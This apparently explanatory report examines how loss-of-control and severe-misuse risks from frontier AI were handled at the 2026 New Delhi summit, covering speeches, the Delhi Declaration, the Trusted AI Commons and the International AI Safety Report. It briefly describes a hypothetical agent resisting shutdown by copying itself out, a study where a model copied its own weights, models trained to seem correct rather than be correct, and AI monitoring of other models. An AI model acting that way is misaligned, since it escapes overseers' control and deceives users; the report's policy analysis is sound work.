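# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

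## The summit series and the risks in question

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and the first in a country of the Global South. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised it, and delegations came from more than 100 countries. The British government had started the series to deal with the dangers of the most advanced AI. By 2026 the agenda also covered jobs, farming, energy use and access to computing power, and observers disagree about how much attention the summit still gave those dangers. Judging this requires defining which dangers count and what it means for a summit to address one.

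### Frontier AI, loss of control and severe misuse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer, while a narrow system does one. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that met this test in 2023 would probably fail it now.

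Loss of control is the harder of the two risks to picture. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. (This review of the scientific evidence, the Safety Report for short, originated in a mandate from the governments at Bletchley.) In one possible scenario, a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, open online accounts and rent computing power. Training has left the agent with a goal its developers did not intend. It copies itself to machines outside the company and keeps working after staff try to shut it down.

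Bengio and colleagues treat such scenarios as hypothetical. In one laboratory study they describe, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud server. The Safety Report, whose evidence predates December 2025, judges that the systems of that date could not cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant skills.

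Such a scenario would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A person could create the tendency by instructing the system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, where a system behaves in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. Training can cause misalignment when it rewards an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a scenario is to end in disaster. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time.

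They also differ on what "loss of control" covers. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus, even on whether people could recover control after losing it. It proposes a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. A chatbot that threatens a user is a deviation at most and falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, so a summit speaker who mentions a misbehaving chatbot is not necessarily talking about the larger risk.

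Severe misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, and the AI may do exactly what it is asked. The usual example is a small group with little laboratory training that uses a model to find a method for making a biological weapon and to work out why a step failed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is uncertain how much such help adds to the real danger. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, and because of laws and weapons treaties, researchers often have to test models on harmless procedures instead of dangerous ones.

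Severe misuse also includes major cyberattacks. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. Most criminal uses of AI are much smaller. AI-written fraudulent emails, for example, are not a catastrophic risk.

Besides these two risks, "AI safety" can refer to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), biased decisions about loans or job applicants, or the loss of work to automation. The Safety Report covers fake content and job losses in separate chapters from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2025 edition also covered bias, but Bengio and colleagues left it out in 2026 when they narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Bletchley Declaration similarly addresses bias, privacy and fairness in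 one paragraph and the dangers of frontier AI in the next.

This distinction sorts the harms by kind and does not rank their importance. Job losses could affect more people than any single cyberattack. Deepfakes are already hurting people, and the evidence for that is far stronger than the evidence for loss of control. But a government can have a thorough policy on deepfakes and none on models that help make pathogens. If both count as "safety", a summit could appear to have covered catastrophic risk at length when nobody there discussed it.

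### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The hosts of the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023, capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments present, including the United States, China and India, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study these risks together and build policies in response, but the declaration does not limit what developers may build.

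Governments became more precise at the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from the end of the summit, lists the two capabilities that ministers singled out: meaningfully helping non-state actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-replication. These are close to severe misuse and loss of control as defined above. India signed the statement. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory.

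At Seoul, sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing the risks of their most advanced models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that further organisations had joined by February 2025. Ten countries and the European Union announced a plan for an international network to advance the science of AI safety. It would build on the work of their safety institutes, public bodies that test and study AI models. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) does not include India among the ten.

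France shifted the focus of the series to innovation and investment, the main themes of its AI Action Summit on 10–11 February 2025. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and the French government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. The joint statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. It is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and undertook to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement omits loss of control, severe misuse and the thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for thresholds ready for discussion before Paris. India signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to, as the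 German broadcaster DW (2025) reported.

People at the Paris summit discussed frontier risks mostly away from the main stage. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of which covered frontier AI, particularly loss of human control. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes organisations hastily arranging talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the first edition of the Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

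India had therefore signed three quite different texts before it became host. In the first two, governments acknowledged dangers from misuse and from failures of control, but they left both out of the third, so India had a precedent for either approach.

### The New Delhi summit

The main venue was Bharat Mandapam, a large convention centre. The organisers planned five days and added a sixth after a heavy public turnout. More than 20 national leaders and about 60 ministers came, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An exhibition with over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries ran alongside the talks. The main political events took place on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally opened the summit, national leaders spoke in a plenary session and company executives met government leaders at an evening round table.

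The organisers arranged the agenda under three themes, People, Planet and Progress, which they called "sutras", a Sanskrit word for guiding principles or threads. Under these themes were seven intergovernmental working groups, called "chakras". *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, describes the focus of each group.

| Working group ("chakra") | Focus |
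|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training, and helping workers move into new kinds of job |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed to serve and represent diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and cooperation between scientists |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
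| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic resources for building AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Productivity and inclusive development |

One of the seven groups covered safety, and it dealt with many subjects besides frontier risk. Among India's own efforts in this area, the press office listed a national AI safety institute, which was still being set up, and 13 projects on responsible AI, including tools to reduce bias. It also listed a programme to make AI affordable for informal workers, which has little to do with safety in any of the senses above.

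India chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group with Brazil and Japan. In December, the Press Information Bureau (2025) named Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, as the Indian chair. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer the week before the summit, said the group planned to produce a "trusted AI commons" and a global governance framework. The commons would collect tools for reducing bias and for evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Depending on which tools were included, the commons could in principle help detect dangerous capabilities. Few details of the framework were available.

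Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". The three main goals he gave for the summit were using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* page has a similar emphasis. It lists disrupted employment, bias and rising energy use as challenges that come with the spread of AI, but does not mention loss of control or severe misuse. The page is written for general visitors, so it is weak evidence of what ministers and researchers went on to discuss, but it does show which problems the organisers chose to present to the public.

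### How to judge visibility

The visibility of a risk at a summit is how often, how prominently and how specifically people addressed it, and whether they agreed to do anything about it. That gives four measures:

- **Frequency** is the number of speeches, sessions and documents that raise the risk, set against the size of the programme. Ten sessions would be a lot at Bletchley and very few at an event the size of New Delhi. Counting uses of the word "safety" does not work, for the reasons given above.
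- **Prominence** depends on who raised the risk and where. A head of government in the leaders' plenary counts for more than a panel in a hotel across town.
- **Specificity** is how clearly a speaker or text identifies the danger. The Paris signatories' wish for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" is at the vague end. The Seoul ministers' language on chemical and biological weapons is at the other, because a reader can tell from it which capability a developer should test for.
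- **Resulting commitments** are things that governments or companies agreed to do about the risk. A promise with a named actor, a task and a date is stronger than a promise to continue a dialogue, even if both are voluntary.

A risk can rank high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a prime minister warns in a keynote that AI could help terrorists make a virus, and the warning leads the news that evening. The risk would be prominent and specific, but if no agreed text then mentioned biological weapons, there would be no commitment for officials to follow up at the next summit. In Paris, loss of control was discussed repeatedly at side events but had little prominence and was left out of the joint statement.

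A risk's absence from a joint declaration is limited evidence of indifference, because every signatory has to accept the wording. A government may care a great deal about a risk and still fail to get it into the text, and CSIS noted that consensus became much harder with more than 100 countries in the room. Leaders need no one else's consent for their own speeches, so what they leave out is better evidence of their priorities.

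## What governments said and signed

### The organisers' aims

Abhishek Singh told Transformer that frontier safety would "remain on the table" but would not be the main item. "The conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park," he said. He accepted that the risks existed and cited Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, as a sign of them. But he said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

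This argument is somewhat persuasive against anyone who predicted a disaster by 2026, but much less so against the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories were mainly worried about abilities that models were still acquiring. Two years without a disaster from weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones. Transformer also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

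Indian officials also had an economic reason, unrelated to how likely a catastrophe is. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the ministry that organised the summit, said in a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". For a government that believes this, the danger is that AI arrives late or costs too much, and a declaration about catastrophic risk would not help with that.

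In line with this outlook, Singh's main request to the frontier companies was that they share data on how people use their models so that governments could plan retraining. The idea carried over into the companies' pledges at the summit.

### Control, misuse and oversight in four speeches

These four speeches are only a sample of those in New Delhi, but the speakers were the summit's host, the previous summit's host, the head of the United Nations and the delegate of the country where most leading AI companies have their headquarters.

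Narendra Modi came closest to discussing loss of control when he said people should "give AI the open sky, but keep the command in our own hands" (official English version, PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He compared this to satellite navigation, where the device suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. That comparison is about people relying too much on a machine's advice, whereas loss of control concerns a system that keeps operating after people try to stop it.

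Modi also compared AI with nuclear power, saying the world had seen both its "destructive force" and its benefits. This was the only point in the speech where he came near the subject of catastrophic harm. He concluded only that AI without direction "leads to disruption", which could mean anything from unemployment to war. He then set out five principles under the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". One was accountable governance with transparent rules and "robust oversight", but he did not say who should oversee what. Near the end he divided people into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and placed India in the second group.

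António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was about as general on this point. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called for "guardrails that preserve human agency, human oversight – and human accountability". People worried about runaway AI agents and people worried about software that rejects welfare claims could both agree with that.

The speakers' concerns about misuse differed from the ones this report covers. Modi asked for global standards against deepfakes. He proposed authenticity labels for digital content, similar to nutrition labels on food, and wanted AI to be safe for children. Emmanuel Macron also spoke at length about children. He said that France was moving to ban social networks for under-15s and invited India to join the effort. The fullest record of his speech, Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), is a machine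 transcript that garbles several names, but the relevant passages also appear in press reports. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) confirms that he made protecting children from "AI and digital-related abuse" a priority of France's presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies.

Otherwise, Macron asked only for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse", and Guterres included "prevent misuse" in a list of aims for a UN meeting. None of the four speakers was specific about severe misuse, and none mentioned biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. Modi's labelling proposal shows that a leader could be quite specific in a short speech when a harm mattered to him.

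Modi's proposal to share AI openly bears on severe misuse. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, whereas India wants it shared. He argued that if code is open, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". This is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, which outsiders often find, but less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Anyone with a copy of such a model can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Modi did not discuss that trade-off.

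The sharpest disagreement was about international oversight. Guterres announced that the UN had appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He also said the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every country, would hold its first session in Geneva in July. He wanted governments to use it to "advance on common safety measures", which he described as a foundation for making national rules compatible. He did not specify the measures or the systems they would cover, but his was the only proposal in the four speeches that gave governments a place and a date for agreeing on AI safety.

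Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation and directs the White House science office, attacked the same forum by name. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) cited it as an example of international bodies that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", then said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy should be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, focusing on safety and "speculative risks" makes markets less competitive, protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He also argued that officials can use safety as an excuse to centralise power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

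The point about established companies is fair, since a large firm can usually afford compliance work more easily than a small one. The argument for purely local rules is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a pathogen or a major cyberattack would not stop at the border of the country whose rules failed. The United States had accepted this at Bletchley, where it joined a declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Kratsios did not say which risks he considers speculative. His examples of "risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity, so it is hard to tell whether he was dismissing loss of control or had not considered it.

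Like Modi, Kratsios brought up nuclear power, but he used it as a warning about fear, which he said had led the world to leave a source of abundance unused for decades. He also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to produce "industry-led, open, and secure" standards for agents. Agents feature in loss-of-control scenarios, so the standards could prove useful, though Kratsios presented them as a way to win public confidence in the technology.

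Macron took a position between the two. He said he was "determined to continue to shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India (B360, *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies*, 2026). He defended Europe as a "safe space" for investment and said that safe spaces win in the long run. He was talking about sovereignty, citizens' data and protecting children, and proposed nothing for the most capable models.

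### The Delhi Declaration

The Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February, and India released it two days later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by then, and found no concrete commitments in it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes a slightly longer list with the text, naming 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris statement, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Getting all of these governments to endorse one text is an achievement.

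The declaration is about 890 words long, with a short section for each of the seven working groups. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" has three sentences. The signatories first call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. They then note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Finally, they welcome the Trusted AI Commons, the shared library of tools that the Safe and Trusted AI working group had planned.

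No part of the declaration mentions frontier models, catastrophic harm, loss of control, biological weapons or the use of AI in cyberattacks. The closest is the phrase about security in AI systems, which would normally mean protecting a system from intruders, such as people trying to steal a model or tamper with it. This matters for severe misuse, because a thief could use a stolen model however they liked, but it is a different problem from stopping an attacker who uses AI against a hospital or a power grid. The phrase "potential security aspects" could cover nearly anything, so it doesn't identify a particular danger for officials to study.

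The passage is close in wording to one in the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published in 2023. The Bletchley signatories listed the risks they meant, then affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi signatories described understanding "security aspects" as "important", without first listing the risks they meant.

At Bletchley, governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI and named safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. The nearest equivalent in the Delhi Declaration is its reference to voluntary measures led by industry. The Bletchley signatories also resolved to support an international network for research on frontier AI safety. The Delhi Declaration includes a network of scientific institutions, but its purpose is to use AI in research. The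 Seoul and Paris signatories referred to Bletchley by name, but the Delhi Declaration mentions no earlier summit.

The 2023 text was also a voluntary statement, not a set of rules, and it is full of phrases like "as appropriate". The main things governments gave up between 2023 and 2026 were a shared acknowledgement that the dangers exist and a promise to work on them together, which have some value to an official who needs a mandate.

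New participants alone do not explain the change. The Indian ministry's list includes the European Union and 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Nearly all the governments that recognised a potential for catastrophic harm in 2023 therefore endorsed a text in 2026 that does not contain the word "risk".

The declaration leaves out most dangers of AI, so the omission of frontier risks doesn't necessarily mean the signatories had stopped caring about them. It doesn't mention deepfakes, although Modi had asked for global standards against them that same day, or the safety of children, which both he and Macron had stressed. It also leaves out bias and privacy. The main exceptions are the demand for energy and natural resources and the need to retrain workers.

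In the declaration's section headings, the working group name "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The text does not contain the words "inclusive", "equity" or "climate". In the American speech, Kratsios criticised a focus on safety and called climate and equity obsessions. The drafters seem to have avoided vocabulary that Washington would not sign. This is an inference from the wording, and other governments may have had other objections. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working document for national delegations, contains a draft marked "revised", so the text changed at least once.

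If the inference is right, the declaration is good evidence of what the United States would accept and fairly poor evidence of what France, Japan or India thought about catastrophic risk. The inference would also help explain how the United States could reject global governance and still endorse the text. The signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times, about once every 89 words.

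### Counting the words

*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on the website of Indian technology policy researcher Sunil Abraham, gives 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. The Bletchley figure seems too high to refer to the main declaration alone. That text has only about 1,135 words, so 82 uses would mean that about one word in every fourteen was "safe" or "safety".

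The table gives a count for the main declaration of each summit: the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

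| Term | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| harm, harmful | 4 (3.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| misuse | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 890 |

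The trend is the same as in Abraham's figures, but it starts much lower. The Bletchley declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times, while he counts 82. It uses "risk" 18 times and "frontier" 8 times, while he counts 57 and 44. The Seoul declaration uses "risk" 4 times and "frontier" twice, while he counts 26 and 15. His Paris figures for all three terms match the main text.

The likely explanation is that Abraham counted different sets of documents. His page describes the figures as covering "major outcome documents", and for Seoul it discusses the statement on safety science and the companies' commitments along with the declaration. For Bletchley it lists only the declaration, but he probably counted other documents too, because the page says the summit framed open models as a safety concern and the declaration does not mention them. A larger set of documents will contain more of almost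 any word, so his counts for different summits are not comparable. He reports that references to safety fell by 84% between Seoul and Paris, but in the main declarations they fell by half.

His Delhi column looks suspicious for another reason, which is that ten of its twelve rows are zero. One would expect a summit that advertised inclusion and open access to score on those rows at least. Yet the column is nearly right. The declaration does not contain "inclusion", "inclusive" or "equitable", and the drafters wrote about "access" and "affordability" instead. The error is in the row for openness, because the signatories do mention "open-source AI applications". (The same page praises the declaration's "explicit embrace of open AI resources", which is hard to square with a zero.)

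In the table, the rate of "safe" and "safety" is a poor guide to how much attention catastrophic risk received. The Seoul text has the highest rate of the four, but it uses "risk" far less than the Bletchley text and does not mention misuse or catastrophe. A third of its uses of "safe" and "safety" are in names, such as the AI Safety Summit or the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The rows for "frontier", "misuse" and "catastrophic" are better guides.

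A count of main declarations also misses what governments put in other documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three outcome documents from Seoul. The statement on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that evades oversight was in the ministers' text, which ministers signed the day after the leaders' declaration. Governments had become more precise in Seoul, though anyone who read only the declaration would think they had become vaguer.

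IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page lists other documents from the summit, including one on AI and child safety, a Framework for the Trusted AI Commons and a Guidance Note on AI Governance. If the summit produced an equivalent of the Seoul ministers' text, it would probably be among the documents of the Safe and Trusted AI working group.

### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the group for India, described its work in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast conversation with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India. The members were governments and international organisations, and no companies took part. Brazil and Japan, which co-chaired the group, agreed with India from the start that regulation should not hold back AI adoption. According to Ravindran, the three disagreed about mechanisms and wording but never about what the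 two products should focus on.

The group held a public conclave in Chennai in December 2025. The announcement, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at Ravindran's university, gives the shared goal as putting safety and governance principles into practice in a "contextually grounded" way. That means starting from how to make AI work safely in the places where people would use it, rather than from what the most capable models might do.

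The Trusted AI Commons is the more concrete of the two products. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, describes it most fully and calls its framework the group's most substantive governance outcome. The framework's premise is that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but often lack the means to apply them. It proposes an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and red-teaming frameworks (procedures for deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

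Any country could take what it needed and adapt it to its own rules, with no obligation to comply. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would supply the material.

Some of these tools could test for catastrophic risks. Red-teaming, for example, can show whether a model will help plan a cyberattack as well as whether it insults its users. But the people describing the Commons have other uses in mind. CPPR's example is a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that checks an AI system for fairness before buying it. Ravindran talked about the lack of tests for frontier models, or products built on them, in places with few resources or little data. With such a test, a health ministry could find out whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in a language its developers had neglected. This is safety work, since a bad answer could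 kill someone, but the test would not show whether the same model could help a novice make a pathogen.

Some tests for biological or cyber capabilities contain hazardous details that their designers have good reason not to publish in an open repository like the Commons. Governments could still share general methods there, but they would need a more restricted channel for the most sensitive tests.

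The guidance note lists issues that a national AI policy should address. It is more modest than the global governance framework that Transformer had reported as the plan, and Ravindran says outright that it is neither a framework nor a policy document. The group started from India's own AI governance guidelines, which Ravindran had also helped to draft. The note includes parts of the Indian system, which relies on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting. Ravindran named building skills and providing computing power as issues that countries should consider alongside regulation.

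In his podcast summary of the note, the chair did not mention loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks. This suggests that dangerous capabilities were not a main concern, though the note may mention them somewhere. Incident reporting could help somewhat, since a government that collects reports of AI failures would have a better chance of spotting a serious one early.

Carnegie India says 22 countries endorsed the note. Ravindran thinks almost none would have if it had been prescriptive. CPPR says 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, endorsed the Commons, and it names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom among them. It is unclear whether the same 22 countries endorsed both. The United States did not endorse the Commons, but it signed the declaration that "recognizes" its development.

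Ravindran uses "safety" broadly. He counts AI taking over a job as a safety issue because he does not think AI is ready to act independently. This is somewhat related to human control, but the danger he describes is people trusting an unreliable system too early, whereas loss of control is a worry about systems that are too capable.

Nidhi Singh asked him in June 2026 how quickly frontier risks were outpacing the frameworks meant to manage them, now that models could find software vulnerabilities on their own and exploit them in several steps. He replied that nobody could quantify it and that people had not really expected this development. He advised using the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. He added that India would have to rely on foreign models for this, because it was not clear that Indian ones could do it. He did not suggest that the Commons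 or the guidance note would help.

Ravindran said the Commons had also not received enough funding to develop its own tools, so for the time being it would collect and publicise what others had made. He hoped this would expose gaps and lead to research funding. He said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had supported the idea when the organisers suggested it, but he mentioned no financial contribution from them.

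The repository had not opened four months after the summit, though Ravindran said in June that his colleagues had begun gathering material and that an announcement would come soon. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has agreed to make the resources more visible through its own collections. The OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs' summary statement 2026* (2026) includes a plan to contribute to the Commons and a call for more open-source tools for the OECD's existing catalogue.

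## The International AI Safety Report 2026 and its presentation in New Delhi

The Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the summit opened in New Delhi. Its account of frontier risks was far more specific than any the delegations wrote there. According to the announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's findings would inform the summit's discussions.

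Two ministers who wrote forewords to the report also linked it to the summit. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote that the report would be "showcased" there. Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose ministry organised the summit, wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. He singled out evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

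That is more specific than anything in the Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "safety" and so does not name the report. But Vaishnaw did not say which capabilities he considered dangerous, and he gave as much space to inclusion, open models and fair access to data and computing power. The foreword shows that the Indian government was willing to associate itself publicly with the subject, but it does not show that the subject was a high priority.

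### How the report is made

The first edition of the review that governments had requested at Bletchley came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award in computing, chairs the project. More than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, including India and China, each nominated one panel member, as did the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union.

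The usual figure of "more than 100 experts" includes the panel and the advisers as well as the writers. Panel members only give technical feedback. The writers decide what to do with it, and Bengio has final responsibility. A government can therefore "back" the report by nominating a panel member without accepting the findings.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may adopt rules that do not work or do harm, while officials who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Abhishek Singh's remark that the worst had not come true leaves out the risk of waiting.

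The report's independence has some practical limits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shares the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. A bigger limit is that much of the evidence on misuse comes from the companies, because only they can see how customers use their models. The report acknowledges this and lists the companies' private knowledge among the main obstacles to good policy.

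### The United States declines to sign

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 panel has no American nominee. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The department did not explain why. Officials may have objected to the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as the country did in January when it left the Paris climate accord and the World Health Organization.

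The US government's refusal to put its name to the report made little difference to the science, since researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities helped write it and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. The refusal matters more politically, because the US government was the one best placed to act on the findings. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States, against 24.2% from China. Michael Kratsios's speech in New Delhi later that month suggests that the government disliked the subject itself, but a general retreat from international agreements could also explain the refusal.

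China kept its seat on the panel. China Daily covered the report favourably, emphasising its discussion of the Chinese government's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues looked at abilities such as deception, persuasion, long-term planning and evading oversight, and judged that the systems of late 2025 could not cause loss of control. To do so, a system would need to combine several of these abilities in the real world over a long period. Researchers had seen only rudimentary versions, and only in laboratories, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

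In 2025, the main weakness of AI agents was in longer tasks, where they lost track of their progress or failed to adapt when something unexpected happened. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The report is less certain about whether a capable system would tend to escape control. One concern is that a model can learn the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still competent, but it had learned to reach a location instead of the coin. Nobody knows how often such errors would produce a dangerous goal in a much more capable system. Bengio and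 colleagues say there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would develop into loss of control, or at what point developers should have to act.

The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the "active" kind, in which an AI system itself undermines human authority. It distinguishes this from the "passive" kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome. Narendra Modi's comparison with satellite navigation was closer to the passive kind. The report partly addresses this in a chapter on human autonomy, which describes a clinical study where doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

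By December 2026 some of this was out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy, and states that "alignment is not solved". It focuses mainly on monitoring. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the monitored model before it does harm. This works only while the actions and written reasoning reveal what the agent is doing.

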